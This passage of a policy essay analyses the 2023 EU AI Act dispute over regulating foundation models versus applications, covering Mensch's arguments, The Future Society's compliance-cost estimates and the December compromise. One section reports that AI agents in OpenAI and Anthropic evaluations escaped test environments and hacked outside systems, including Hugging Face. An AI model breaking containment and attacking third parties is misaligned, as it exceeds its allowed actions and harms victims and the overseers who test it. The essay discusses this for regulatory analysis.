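*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper by Italy, France and Germany, gave almost no reasons for its claim that AI's risks lie in its applications. Mensch gave several, in public statements in autumn 2023 and in interviews over the following months. He argued that a model is a neutral tool, that nobody can define safety until a product has a purpose, that duties on application makers would push developers towards safer models, and that rules on the technology favour large companies. Aleph Alpha added that such rules go out of date. A lawmaker could accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

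### A tool like a programming language

On 16 November 2023, two days before the non-paper, Mensch published a statement, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, arguing that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He wrote that governments deal with malware written in the programming language C by banning the malware and strengthening networks, not by restricting the language. He regarded language models as a more abstract way of programming a computer, and wrote that "nothing in their behaviour justifies a change in the regulatory framework". In an interview from that December, published in *Open Models (w/ Arthur Mensch) and Video Models (w/ Stefano Ermon)* (Midha, Mensch and Ermon, 2024), he said that people were confusing models with applications and that he saw no point in regulating "just a mathematical tool".

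The analogy is somewhat persuasive. A model that can find flaws in computer code is as useful to a company repairing its systems as to a thief breaking into them, and examining the model will not reveal who will use it. According to an automated podcast summary on TubeGraph, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that a law requiring developers to ensure the safety of a raw model would in practice stop them from releasing it, because they can control only the products built on top. The public would then get products such as ChatGPT but not the underlying models, and power would be concentrated in a few companies. Andrew Ng, another AI researcher, made a similar argument against California's SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom adopted part of it when he vetoed the bill.

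But installing C doesn't teach someone how to write malware, whereas a language model may supply the missing skill. Mistral's own first model gave detailed instructions for making a bomb, which Meta's Llama, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Bard refused to do. "It was not a mistake," Mensch said, according to Sifted. He thought it safest to build a model that answers everything and then instruct it on what to refuse, and he considered the application maker responsible for safe distribution. Mistral's part was to offer developers tools for adding such limits, but anyone could download the model without the limits.

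The Future of Life Institute's *Protect the EU AI Act* (2023) compared the argument that AI models are neutral tools to the slogan that guns don't kill people, people do. It accepted that people are an essential cause of any harm, but pointed out that limits on developing and distributing a technology can make it less destructive whoever uses it. The EU already restricts public sales of certain chemicals because people can make explosives from them, even though most buyers have innocent purposes.

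Defenders of the analogy can answer that instructions for making bombs were available long before language models, so a model adds little. Mensch made a similar argument to Gil in early 2024, saying that evidence for the danger of AI-assisted bioweapons was lacking and that generating text "is never an enabler of very harmful behavior". In his view, even misinformation depends on how widely people can spread it, not on how easily they can write it.

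This answer abandons the analogy, though. If text models are safe because they cannot do much harm, then the risk depends on what a model can do, which a developer can investigate before any application exists. In the same conversation, Mensch called deepfakes and imitated voices "very concerning" and said that Mistral had avoided the problem by focusing on text. He was distinguishing between kinds of model by their risk, without referring to a particular application.

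By June 2026 another developer, Anthropic, had acted on the same distinction and decided to withhold its model Mythos. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) saw the decision as a possible new norm, under which defenders would get dangerous capabilities before attackers did. A company can gain by exaggerating how dangerous, and therefore how powerful, its model is, but withholding a model would make no sense if its risk depended entirely on the applications other people might build.

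### Safety and purpose

Mensch's point about testing is stronger. He made it in an interview on the podcast Unsupervised Learning, *CEO and Co-Founder of Mistral Arthur Mensch on the Next Frontiers*. According to an automated summary on TubeGraph, he wanted lawmakers to treat AI from a "product safety perspective", as they treat other software. The maker says what the product should do, and then someone checks whether it does.

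A general-purpose model has no such specification. If a model invents a detail in one answer out of a hundred, a novelist looking for plots may not care, but a hospital calculating drug doses would find that error rate intolerable. The developer can measure errors on sample questions, but whether the rate is low enough depends on the job, who relies on the answers and whether anyone checks them. Language models are also partly random, so one correct answer does not guarantee the next. Mensch concluded that application makers need ways to verify their products continuously. He saw this mainly as a technical problem that regulation would not solve.

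The original design of the AI Act supports Mensch's argument, since he was defending the approach the Commission had started with. The legal scholar Margot Kaminski (2026) describes the Act as built at its core on Europe's product safety regime, and the later provisions on general-purpose AI as a departure from it.

Still, a developer can test some things without knowing what the product will be, such as whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, can break into a computer, or repeats personal data from its training. Mensch's word "engine" fits his argument poorly, because European regulators certify aircraft engines separately from the aircraft that carry them. He could reply that an aircraft engine has only one purpose, whereas a language model has thousands. That is a good reason not to expect a model test to prove that every later product is safe, but the test is still useful,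 just as an engine test is useful without proving that the whole aircraft is safe.

Mensch did not dispute that testing models can be useful, and he said that Mistral already evaluated its models and red-teamed them, meaning that people deliberately attacked them to find weaknesses. According to a second TubeGraph summary of the same interview, he objected to the law forcing developers to run such tests and to anyone treating the results as proof that a product is safe. The three governments also accepted some testing. The technical sheets they proposed, known as model cards, could include the results of red-teaming for security. They also wanted the codes of conduct to ensure "the security of the foundation models against abuse", which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that the technology has no risks of its own.

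### Pressure from buyers

Mensch argued that competition would make models safer even if lawmakers regulated only applications. Application makers with a legal duty to show that their products work would look for models they could control and verify, and developers would improve their models to win these customers. According to TubeGraph, he called this "second order pressure".

Buyers already set requirements for suppliers in other industries. Carmakers set detailed requirements for brakes and airbags because they are responsible for the finished car, and they often know better than a regulator what to require. Buyers would also adapt their requirements to new products without a new law. But this works only if the buyer can detect faults, has another supplier available, and suffers some loss if it chooses badly.

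If models become interchangeable commodities, a software firm can replace one that misbehaves within days. Mensch's argument is therefore stronger in a market with many similar models than in the oligopoly that Mistral had described to its investors a few months earlier. But a competitive market rewards only the qualities that buyers can see, so buyers who cannot tell a carefully trained model from a carelessly trained one will tend to choose the cheaper one.

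The main difficulty with regulating only applications in 2023 was that it was hard to see inside the models they used. Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models called it "myopic" to place every burden on application developers, because model providers often have the bargaining power to shape the contracts. It cited its own index of model developers' disclosures as evidence that the whole field lacked transparency. The Future of Life Institute argued that model developers would have little incentive to design adequate safety controls if the law burdened only downstream firms, which know less about a model's capabilities and risks.

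The German AI Association (2023), which represented more than 400 companies and was an ally of Mensch in the debate, made the same concession. It was "of the firm opinion" that the AI Act should focus on high-risk applications, but it also reported that members who built on other companies' models were worried. Without sufficient documentation, it wrote, they faced costly compliance work and "a liability risk that they cannot adequately manage". The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represented smaller digital businesses, also wanted requirements on foundation models. Some of the firms that were supposed to put pressure on model developers were therefore asking lawmakers to help.

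A duty on developers to disclose what they know would make the mechanism work better, but that duty would be a model-level rule. The model cards the governments proposed would have been a weak version of such a rule. The Future of Life Institute objected that many developers already published model cards, and that the cards contain the developer's own assessment with no outside check.

Even fully informed buyers would give other people only limited protection. Job applicants rejected by a hiring tool, for example, do not choose the model it uses. If the law makes the software firm and the employer liable for discrimination, both have a reason to consider applicants, and Mensch's mechanism may then work, but it fails when a model leads to harm without a firm in between.

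### Thresholds and incumbents

On 24 October 2023, the day of the fourth trilogue, Aleph Alpha and two other start-ups, Lengoo and Nyonic, attacked Spain's plan to put "very capable" foundation models in a separate tier based on the computing power used to train them. In the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), the companies and the industry association argued that a fixed computing threshold would need constant updating, that developers could easily get around it, and that it had no bearing on a model's risk.

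Parts of their technical case were wrong. They described the measure as operations per second, which is a computer's speed, but such a threshold counts the total operations in a training run. They associated it with ordinary processors instead of the graphics chips used to train language models. They also denied any correlation between computing power and capability, although Mensch told Gil a few months later that Mistral's next models would be more powerful because the company was putting more computing power into them.

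They were right that a numerical threshold would become outdated. Two days after negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December, Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B, a much smaller model than the older GPT-3.5 that matched or beat it on many benchmarks, according to Verfassungsblog's *What's Missing from the EU AI Act* (2023). A campaign group that wanted binding rules also distrusted size as a measure. It wrote in AlgorithmWatch's *Generative AI must be neither the stowaway nor the gravedigger* (2023) that a large model is not necessarily unsafe and that an ill-intentioned user can do a lot of harm with an average one.

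Computing power is a rough guide to a model's capability, and it becomes less reliable as engineers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. A legislature can partly compensate by letting an agency revise the computing threshold. Rules about applications can also become outdated, as the Commission's 2021 proposal did when ChatGPT appeared. But when the law does cover a use, the rule tends to last. A duty to check a hiring tool for bias is the same whether the tool uses a language model or an older statistical method. Technology trade associations appealed to this kind of "tech neutrality" in DOT Europe's *AI Act*, published on 27 November 2023.

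Mensch also complained to Unsupervised Learning that regulating the technology favours large companies, which can send "an army of lawyers", in the words of TubeGraph's summary, to influence regulators and the bodies that write technical standards. On another occasion he said that "regulation favours the big players" and named the AI Act as one example, according to Paperjam, a Luxembourg business magazine.

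That is plausible, but application-level rules also favour large companies. They rely on technical standards, which the same lawyers can try to influence, and they apply to far more small firms. The German AI Association also predicted that if application makers bear a legal risk they cannot assess, they will prefer developers rich enough to promise to cover their losses. Leaving models unregulated could therefore strengthen the largest developers.

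A high threshold is the simplest way to spare small developers, yet the three governments said they were "opposed to a two-tier approach for foundation models". A threshold protects a start-up only until the start-up grows past it, and Mistral intended to grow. Mensch's view of the law has since softened. Bertuzzi (2025) reported that in March 2025 Mensch still thought the law premature and too focused on technology, but called it "in a workable state" and said that regulation was not Europe's biggest problem.

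### A biased hiring tool

Suppose that the hiring tool from the earlier example ranks applicants with foreign-sounding names below equally qualified applicants with local ones.

Under application-level rules, the software firm would have to look for the problem. It could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the name and compare the rankings, without knowing how the model was trained. The model's developer could not do this as well, because it does not know which jobs, applicants or scoring instructions the tool will involve. If the firm found a bias, it could delete names before the applications reached the model, change the model's instructions or switch to another model. The employer's trained staff might catch what the firm had missed.

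The fault is harder to repair than to detect. After the firm deletes the names, the model may pick up the same signal from a home town, a school or a turn of phrase. The firm cannot inspect the original training data or afford to train a replacement, so it may correct one symptom after another without finding the cause. Other hiring tools built on the model may have the same fault, and each firm would have to discover it separately. Muller warned in a statement to the German parliament that widely used models can become "singular points of failure" whose security flaws and biases spread to countless applications.

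Under rules that covered only models, the developer would examine its training data for bias and document what it found. If the fault came from that data, one investigation could help every firm that used the model. But the tool may instead have learned an employer's prejudices when the software firm adapted the model to that employer's past hiring decisions. No test of the original model would reveal this, and the AI law would not require the software firm or the employer to check.

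Mensch's side has the stronger argument in this case. The firms that deal most directly with applicants can define what fair treatment means for a particular job and test for it, so they should bear the main duty. They would do this better if the developer had to tell them about the training data and known weaknesses. The Future of Life Institute went too far when it wrote that biased training data will increase discriminatory outputs "irrespective of what product developers do", since a firm can filter the applications or reject the model. But the institute was right that the developer's choices affect how much work is left for everyone else.

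### A downloaded model and a criminal

Suppose a criminal downloads a model's weights, runs them on a rented computer and uses the model to write malware and fraudulent emails. The developer has no contract with him and does not know he exists, and nobody has built a product for sale.

Application-level regulation contributes almost nothing here. The criminal is the only person building or running anything, and someone who ignores the law against fraud will also ignore a duty to keep technical documentation. Pressure from buyers doesn't help either, because the criminal wants a model without restrictions. That leaves the remedy in Mensch's statement about C, which is to ban the malware and strengthen the networks. Governments would need to do both anyway, but neither gives the developer a reason to check how much its model helps an attacker.

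Rules on models can apply before release. The developer could measure how much the model helps a beginner write working malware, compared with a search engine and with models already available. Depending on the result, it could remove some of the training data, teach the model to refuse certain requests, delay the release or keep the weights private. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot recall them. Refusals alone will not stop a determined criminal, because anyone with the weights can alter the model. As Howard warned, the only effective safeguard for a sufficiently dangerous model may therefore be to withhold the weights, which would also deny access to honest users.

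"I don't see any risk associated with open sourcing models," Mensch told TIME in May 2024. He could not foresee withholding a model because of its capabilities, which he called predictable, and he argued that the safest technologies today, such as those in cybersecurity and operating systems, are open source. But open software becomes safer when people find flaws, publish fixes and install them to protect themselves, and a criminal has no reason to install an update that makes his model refuse his requests. A fair assessment would also count the benefits of openness, which lets outside researchers study a model and defenders use it.

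The developer may also be in a country beyond the EU's legal reach, and a strict European law would not stop the criminal from downloading that developer's model instead. CEPS describes a scenario in which open-source developers gradually adopt more responsible release practices because they value their reputations and their access to the European market. It also cites the consultancy PwC's finding that the time between a new model's release and its use as a weapon shrank dramatically during 2025. Checks before release are more useful to defenders when they have less time to react afterwards.

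This case supports model-level regulation, but only for models that give criminals substantially more help than they could already get. The developer of a weak model might run a short test, find nothing new and release the model. This is an argument for adjusting the duty to the model's capabilities. Spain had tried to do roughly that with computing power.

### Dividing the duties

Most critics of the non-paper wanted developers and application makers to share duties, and Aleph Alpha's stated position was the same. In the European AI Forum's October statement, the company and its partners accepted duties for every foundation model, including internal red-teaming and documentation of the training data, evaluation results and environmental impact. Developers who published the model, its risk documentation and a guide to responsible use would have no further duties. Those who kept their models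 closed would also have to commission red-teaming by vetted outsiders before entering the market and undergo independent audits afterwards.

The plan regulates models themselves, and it is quite demanding for closed ones. This contradicts Aleph Alpha's own lobby papers. The signatories called the plan a "possible middle ground", so Aleph Alpha may have been offering a fallback while still hoping for the non-paper's approach. The plan would have helped in the hiring case by giving the software firm the information it lacked. It would have done much less about the criminal, because it placed the lightest duties on models that anyone could download.

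In December 2023 Stanford CRFM proposed a compromise between the positions of the EU institutions. Commercial and well-resourced developers would register each model in a public database and publish a report covering the sources and size of its training data, the computing power and energy used, its abilities and limits, its foreseeable risks, and any steps taken to reduce them. The researchers judged that most of these items would cost developers little, because developers already collected the information for their own purposes, but the researchers did not count legal fees.

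A higher tier would carry heavier duties, including data governance, cybersecurity, red-teaming, outside audits and reports of serious incidents. Stanford CRFM proposed assigning models to this tier by their demonstrated effect on society rather than by computing power. Possible measures included how many paying customers a model had, how many products were built on it, and how many of those products were high-risk. The EU's planned AI Office would set the threshold and could change it quickly. Because open models are harder to track, downstream developers would declare which models they used.

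Basing duties on a model's measured impact answers the complaint that computing power is a poor guide to risk. It also suits faults like the hiring tool's, which do more damage as more firms use the model. It works less well for the downloaded model. A new release has no customers, so the heavier duties would apply only after it had spread, when its developer could no longer take back the weights. Stanford CRFM presented the plan as a politically feasible compromise, not as ideal regulation.

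Some advocates of open-source AI also supported binding rules on models. In Open Future's *The EU should not trust AI companies to self-regulate* (2023), Paul Keller and Zuzanna Warso wrote that independent open-source developers could not meet the Parliament's requirements for foundation models. Their organisation, together with Creative Commons, Hugging Face, GitHub and others, had therefore proposed basic transparency for every model, with further duties only for models deployed at scale by organisations with more resources. Keller and Warso pointed out that documentation is already normal practice in well-run open-source projects.

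AlgorithmWatch proposed dividing responsibility according to what each party decides. The developer chooses the training data and methods, while the deployer decides how to use the model in a particular setting. The group also warned that Spain's draft could let a developer escape responsibility for later uses by forbidding them in its terms of service and making reasonable efforts to detect abuse.

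*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) develops this approach into four principles. A party's duties should depend on what it controls, what harm it can foresee, how much it benefits and what it can fix. In the hiring example, the developer can foresee that a model trained on human writing may contain prejudice, and only the developer can change the training. The employer knows who is applying, and only the employer can put a person in charge of the decision.

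Teichmann treats open weights as a reason to relax some of the developer's duties, because the developer gives up control over what happens to the model after release. This is reasonable for duties that continue after release, such as monitoring use. It is a poor reason to relax a duty to test the model beforehand, when the developer still has complete control, including over whether to release it.

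### Harm without an application

All of these proposals assume that a model does harm after someone outside the developer obtains it. But in July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, when the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic had also disclosed that agents got out of its test environments and hacked other systems.

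The attack on Hugging Face involved no application maker and no buyer who could have demanded a safer model, and the victim was another company. A defender of Mensch's view could answer that an evaluation is itself a use, and that the law should hold OpenAI responsible as the user. But a special duty to contain models during tests would bind developers before any product existed, so it would still be regulation of models.

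A model-level rule can also apply too late. Article 28b required developers to do their checks before putting a model on the market, which leaves their duties unclear for models they are still testing or never release. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such tests, The Next Web reported in *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). To prevent accidents of this kind, a law would have to govern how developers contain their models during training and testing, even if no one outside the company ever uses them.

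## The claim that compliance costs would be fatal

Lawmakers who found rules on models sensible in principle might still have rejected them if they would put Europe's few developers out of business. Cédric O made that case in the strongest terms, warning in 2023 that the AI Act could kill Mistral. Corporate Europe Observatory also quotes him as writing that the Act's treatment of foundation models "de facto prohibits the emergence of European" large language models. The open letter he helped to organise that June was milder, predicting "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks", which would not necessarily be fatal.

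Others raised similar concerns in November. DigitalEurope, a technology trade association, asked lawmakers not to regulate Europe's new model developers "out of existence", according to ITPro's *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”*. IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure* reported that France and Germany argued in the negotiations that home-grown companies such as Mistral would suffer.

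Mistral had sounded calmer in the summer. A month after the Parliament adopted Article 28b, the company said it intended to comply fully with the coming Act, according to The Irish Times' *Will regulation help or hinder AI innovation in Europe?* (2023). The column even suggested that regulation might be why Mistral could succeed against its American rivals. The company may have expected a lighter final text, but its promise is hard to reconcile with the claim that compliance costs would be fatal.

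Mistral, Aleph Alpha and Meta are not known to have published any estimate of what Article 28b would cost them, or to have said publicly that their margins were too low to bear the cost. Mensch told an investor in April 2024 that model companies had lower margins than software companies usually do, but he did not connect this with regulation. The argument that thin margins made compliance unaffordable is an inference by analysts and needs to be tested separately from what O said.

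### The Future Society's estimate

Shortly before the final trilogue, The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, supplied the missing number. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b, the most demanding text still under negotiation, to get an upper bound. The group was not neutral, since it recommended stricter binding rules than those then under discussion for models trained with at least 10^24 FLOP. It also called its figures "rough" and its calculations "back-of-the-envelope", because no technical standards for the article existed.

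The group first estimated what a developer invests in a model. For OpenAI's GPT-4, it assumed 25,000 specialised chips at $12,500 each, or about €289 million, plus €124 million for networking and other hardware, €41.4 million for a year's labour and €1.9 million for energy. For other models, it scaled the hardware and energy costs in proportion to training compute and kept the labour cost the same.

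It then added up the cost of compliance. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, there were three items:

- **Internal evaluation, €362,500.** Five extra employees would work for three months at San Francisco salaries. Two of them would be researchers on €424,906 a year, the highest advertised salary the group could find for such work.
- **External evaluation, €101,162.** Outside experts would spend ten days on the model at $3,000 a day, with help from the developer's staff and a €30,000 fee for support. One model in ten would fail and need a second evaluation.
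- **Documentation and quality management, €360,000.** The group based this on the Commission's 2021 figures for a high-risk application.

The total is about €824,000. The table shows the cost for each model size, using the group's assumption that internal evaluation takes a third longer with every tenfold increase in compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Investment | Compliance bill | Share of investment |
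|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €60.7 million | €0.82 million | 1.34% |
| 10^25 | €234.5 million | €0.98 million | 0.42% |
| GPT-4, about 2 × 10^25 | €456.5 million | €1.03 million | 0.22% |
| 10^26 | €1,992.5 million | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

(Dividing €824,000 by €60.7 million gives 1.36%. The published 1.34% comes from adding the compliance bill to the investment first.)

The Future Society called these costs "negligible", but its own figures partly support the companies' complaint. Between the smallest and the largest model, investment grows 33-fold while the compliance bill less than doubles, so compliance takes up a share of investment 19 times as high for the smallest model as for the largest.

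### Applying the estimate to Mistral

The weakest assumption is the labour cost. The Future Society halved OpenAI's 2022 staff costs and applied the result, €41.4 million, to every developer. For a 10^24 FLOP model, that amount is more than two-thirds of the investment. Mistral had about 22 employees in late 2023. At a generous €200,000 each, they would have cost €4.4 million a year.

If we keep the group's €19.3 million for hardware and energy and put labour at €4.4 million, the investment falls to €23.7 million. The €824,000 compliance cost is then about 3.4% by the group's method, or two and a half times the published share.

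Compliance would take up a larger share of the cost of smaller models. The Future Society assumed a tiered law and examined only models from 10^24 FLOP upwards, and the six private developers it listed in that group did not include Mistral. Article 28b had no such threshold and would have applied to far smaller models. If Mistral had trained a model with 10^23 FLOP, hardware and energy would have cost €1.9 million, and with the same payroll the investment would have been €6.3 million. Internal evaluation would have been somewhat shorter, reducing the compliance cost to roughly €733,000, but that is still about 10% of the total. This result is only an indication, because it extends The Future Society's method beyond the range it was designed for.

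Other assumptions probably make the cost estimate too high. The group noted that salaries in San Francisco are two to three times those in the EU. Halving the assumed salaries would reduce the estimate for the 10^24 FLOP model to about €620,000. The largest part of the €360,000 for paperwork is a quality-management system, which serves the whole company, so a developer should not have to pay for it again with each model.

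However, the group counted only work it thought Article 28b would add to existing practice. It assumed that companies already attacked their own models to find weaknesses and trained them to avoid harmful speech. This described OpenAI reasonably well, but was less true of Mistral, which left such limits to application makers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a Stanford University study found that developers largely did not comply with the Parliament's proposed requirements and scored especially low on disclosing copyrighted data and energy use. The group's estimate has no separate item for summarising copyrighted training material or checking training data for bias.

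To judge whether a company could survive the compliance costs, we need to compare them with the money it has rather than with its investment. Mistral raised €105 million in its first funding round in June 2023 and had released six language models by the following May. If each had cost as much to evaluate and document as a 10^24 FLOP model, and the company had set up one quality-management system for all of them, the total would have been about €3.3 million, or 3% of that round. Even if the paperwork and testing that The Future Society priced had cost three times as much, Mistral could have paid for them and survived, though it would have had less to spend on computing.

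### Margins and volume

The inference about thin margins can be tested with two imaginary firms, each with revenue of €10 million and one new model to bring into compliance. The first has a profit margin of 5% and makes €500,000 before compliance, which the bill of €824,000 turns into a loss of €324,000. The second has a margin of 60% and makes €6 million, of which the bill takes about 14%.

Commoditization could matter because it lowers margins. A firm with a 5% margin needs about €16.5 million in revenue to cover one model's compliance costs, while a firm with a 60% margin needs less than €1.4 million. Sales volume also matters. Aleph Alpha's 2023 sales were less than €1 million, so even a 60% margin would not have covered those costs. Its problem was a lack of customers, which no law on models had caused.

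Young companies that depend on investors' money also rarely have profits that compliance costs could reduce. Mensch told the French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that a large data centre costing about $10 billion a year could bring in about $20 billion, so the gross margin on supplying AI services was around 50%. But gross margin leaves out the cost of developing models. Mistral was spending about €1 billion on research and development that year and aiming for €1 billion in revenue, so even a 50% margin on all its revenue would cover only half of that spending. Mensch also conceded that the industry had not fully reached the returns he described.

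He told the inquiry that AI was a high-margin business and the place for a European company to start, while storage, databases and other traditional cloud services were low-margin, according to the Assemblée nationale's record. This does not fit the theory that model developers were fighting regulation because their product had become a low-margin commodity. However, he was speaking three years after the lobbying over Article 28b. He was also asking the state to buy European AI, which gave him a reason to make the business sound attractive, and he may have been describing Mistral's services as a whole rather than the models alone.

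### When customers pay the bill

If every developer has to comply, they might all pass the cost on to customers through higher prices. Whether they can depends on the kind of cost.

Suppose a law adds 10 cents to the cost of each unit sold. In a competitive market, the share of this cost passed on to buyers through the price is roughly *S*/(*S* + *D*). *S* measures how strongly sellers change the quantity they offer when the price changes, and *D* measures how strongly buyers change the quantity they want. If sellers can easily add or remove capacity, *S* is large and customers pay nearly all of the 10 cents. If capacity is fixed, *S* is close to zero and sellers absorb the cost.

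Developers would not have passed most of the cost of complying with Article 28b on to customers this way. Testing and documentation are fixed costs, which raise prices only after some developers, possibly the weakest, have left the market and competition has weakened.

The same duties also cost a developer more per unit if it sells less. Mensch told the inquiry that one of Mistral's models cost customers €1 per million input tokens in 2026. Suppose two developers each face the €824,000 bill, and one sells 10 trillion tokens over its model's life while the other sells a hundred times as many. The smaller one has to recover about 8 cents per million tokens, and the larger one less than a tenth of a cent. If their models are interchangeable, the larger developer can hold its price steady and the smaller one must do the same. This example is also illustrative, but it helps explain Mensch's complaint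 that only fairly solid companies can overcome the added cost of regulation.

Passing on the cost is even harder when a rival such as Meta can cover it from advertising revenue. Rivals that stay out of the European market would not have to comply, so they could compete with European developers elsewhere without bearing the cost. In 2026, however, Mistral made about three-quarters of its sales in Europe, where its competitors faced the same law.

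By then Mensch was also saying that chips, memory and electricity were in short supply and that customers were asking for more tokens than they had planned to use. In such a market, the price depends on what buyers will pay, so new costs come out of sellers' margins, but sellers are likely to have the margins to cover them.

### Liability, delay and trade secrets

The June letter mentioned liability as well as compliance, and The Future Society's estimate leaves liability out. A 1% chance of a €50 million judgment costs €500,000 on average, which is less than the compliance bill, but the judgment itself would ruin most start-ups. A large company can treat the average as a business expense, while a small one has to worry about the worst case or buy insurance, which may not be available.

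Developers that release open weights are particularly exposed to liability because they have no contract with most users that could limit it. However, Article 28b was mainly a list of duties for developers to fulfil before release. It was uncertain how far breaching those duties would have exposed a developer to lawsuits, and the letter did not quantify the risk.

Delay is easier to estimate. The group assumes that internal evaluation of a 10^24 FLOP model takes three months and external evaluation at least one more. If a developer could begin evaluating only after finishing the model, it would release the model at least four months late. Mensch estimated in 2024 that algorithmic progress was a hundredfold in three years. At that pace, a rival starting four months later could reach the same result with about 40% less computing. Four months' wages for 22 people on €200,000 a year come to nearly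 €1.5 million, more than the whole compliance bill.

That is the worst case, because Article 28b called for testing throughout development. A sensible developer would do much of it while training the model, and staff not involved in testing could start on the next model. Still, a delay of even a few weeks could cost a start-up more than the evaluators' fees.

The third omission is that a public summary of copyrighted training material could reveal some of what a company knows about choosing and preparing data. A start-up with less money than its rivals may depend on that knowledge. The summary could also help copyright holders decide whom to sue. In lobbying papers reviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft called the disclosure "disproportionate and burdensome" and Google called it "unnecessary and difficult to implement". Mistral's early publicity makes this objection harder to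 judge in its case. In July 2023 The Irish Times reported that the company would make both its models and its data fully open, which would have left little to hide. Mistral later published weights but kept its training data private.

These three costs are the best remaining basis for O's warning. They could have been larger than the costs The Future Society counted, and a single lawsuit could have been fatal. But their size was uncertain, so they support only the claim that the rules might have put Mistral out of business.

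### Rules on applications cost money too

Several of the figures that circulated in this debate covered AI products or systems rather than models alone. An ITPro article on foundation models cited Commission data suggesting that a small or medium-sized business would spend around €300,000 to bring one AI product into compliance. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats earlier estimates of up to €400,000, or as much as 17% of development costs, for some systems and models. According to *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act*, Germany's Federal Statistical Office estimated in 2024 that compliance for a high-risk system would cost roughly $600,000 initially and $100,000 a year after that.

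The Commission's and the German figures are compliance costs for products, so they are evidence about the application-level rules that Mistral and Aleph Alpha preferred. They are of the same order of magnitude as The Future Society's estimate for a model, but many more companies would have to pay them, and most of those companies are smaller than a model developer.

In the hiring example, the software firm would have to comply whether or not the law also covered the model. Good documentation from the developer might make this cheaper. If it saved each firm €30,000, a tenth of the Commission's figure, 28 firms building high-risk products on the model would together save more than the developer's €824,000. The saving is hypothetical, and the developer would pay while others benefited. But exempting the developer could raise the total cost of the law.

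### What developers have reported since

The obligations for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but hardly any company has published what compliance costs them. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* points out that the EU's Code of Practice gives no figure either and says only that assessing and reducing systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources".

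Mensch gave the most concrete number when he told the parliamentary inquiry under oath in May 2026 that Mistral's compliance team had "pas moins de cinq personnes" (no fewer than five people). They dealt with data protection and copyright law as well as the AI Act, and with national authorities in 27 countries. He called this tedious but manageable ("jouable") for a company of Mistral's size. Mistral had 1,000 employees by then, so five people made up 0.5% of its workforce. At €200,000 each, they would cost €1 million a year, or a thousandth of the research budget. That excludes any fees for outside lawyers and the work of a separate team for safety and security, which Mistral's customers also wanted.

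Mensch said that the same rules would frighten an entrepreneur starting out and tempt them to leave for the United States. But he named the lack of a single market as Europe's main regulatory burden. He had signed hundreds of documents to open offices in about ten European countries, each with its own labour law and taxes.

O testified the next day and made the same distinction. He said that rules based on a model's training compute were "pas un problème" (not a problem) for a company that had raised as much as Mistral, but that they were a problem for small firms, which had to spend their money on lawyers and compliance staff. When the rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, asked which articles caused the trouble, he could not recall and said that there was a lot of paperwork. He also said that developers who used more than a certain amount of compute had to request authorisation, whereas the Act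 requires them to notify the Commission. He had left Mistral more than two years earlier, which may explain these lapses, but his testimony adds little evidence about costs.

Chatelain remarked that the AI Act had not stopped Mistral from growing. O answered that Mistral was older than the Act, and that it was a very good question whether anyone could have founded it afterwards. Earlier in the same hearing, according to the Assemblée nationale's record, he had praised a new French start-up founded by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, which raised €1 billion within weeks "sur une simple idée" (on a mere idea). Investors were evidently willing to back a new AI company under the Act, though few founders are as famous as LeCun, and his success does not show whether others gave up before they started. O himself said that the first problem for European start-ups was finding money to grow.

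There is little research on smaller developers. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed companies and civil society groups in 15 sessions and held a workshop with 15 participants. They heard about high compliance costs, excessive documentation, sceptical investors and a disproportionate burden on smaller firms, but also that compliance could be a competitive advantage. The study covers the whole Act. The German AI Association, which had lobbied for a focus on high-risk applications, supported the study. Such interviews can identify what companies find difficult, but not how much a typical model developer spends.

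*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that developers who share models on Hugging Face rarely mentioned the Act explicitly, and that the mentions were mostly about who was responsible rather than how anyone had complied. Some developers wrote that the Act did not apply because theirs was not a general-purpose model. The lack of mentions might mean that compliance is cheap for small developers, that most are exempt, or that many are ignoring the law.

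Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026, nearly 29 times the size of its first round, at a valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Euronews' *French start-up Mistral AI raises €3 billion in Samsung-led round* (2026) dates the announcement to 8 September, just over a year after the model obligations began to apply. A European developer can therefore succeed under duties on models. This does not directly test O's warning, though, because lawmakers adopted lighter duties than those in Article 28b.

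Aleph Alpha stopped trying to build the largest models eleven months before the obligations applied, so its decision is no evidence for the warning that compliance costs would be fatal either.

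## The December 2023 compromise and what the companies obtained

On 27 November 2023, nine days before the next trilogue, negotiators met again but made no progress on foundation models. The Parliament's team was willing to accept a code of conduct if the Act also imposed some basic obligations, such as giving technical information to firms that build on a model. For models that posed systemic risks, it wanted binding rules on cybersecurity, testing and environmental standards. The Spanish presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

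The trilogue opened on 6 December and ended with a deal on the night of 8 to 9 December, after about 36 hours of negotiation. The governments accepted binding rules on models, and the Parliament gave up much of Article 28b.

### The duties in the final Act

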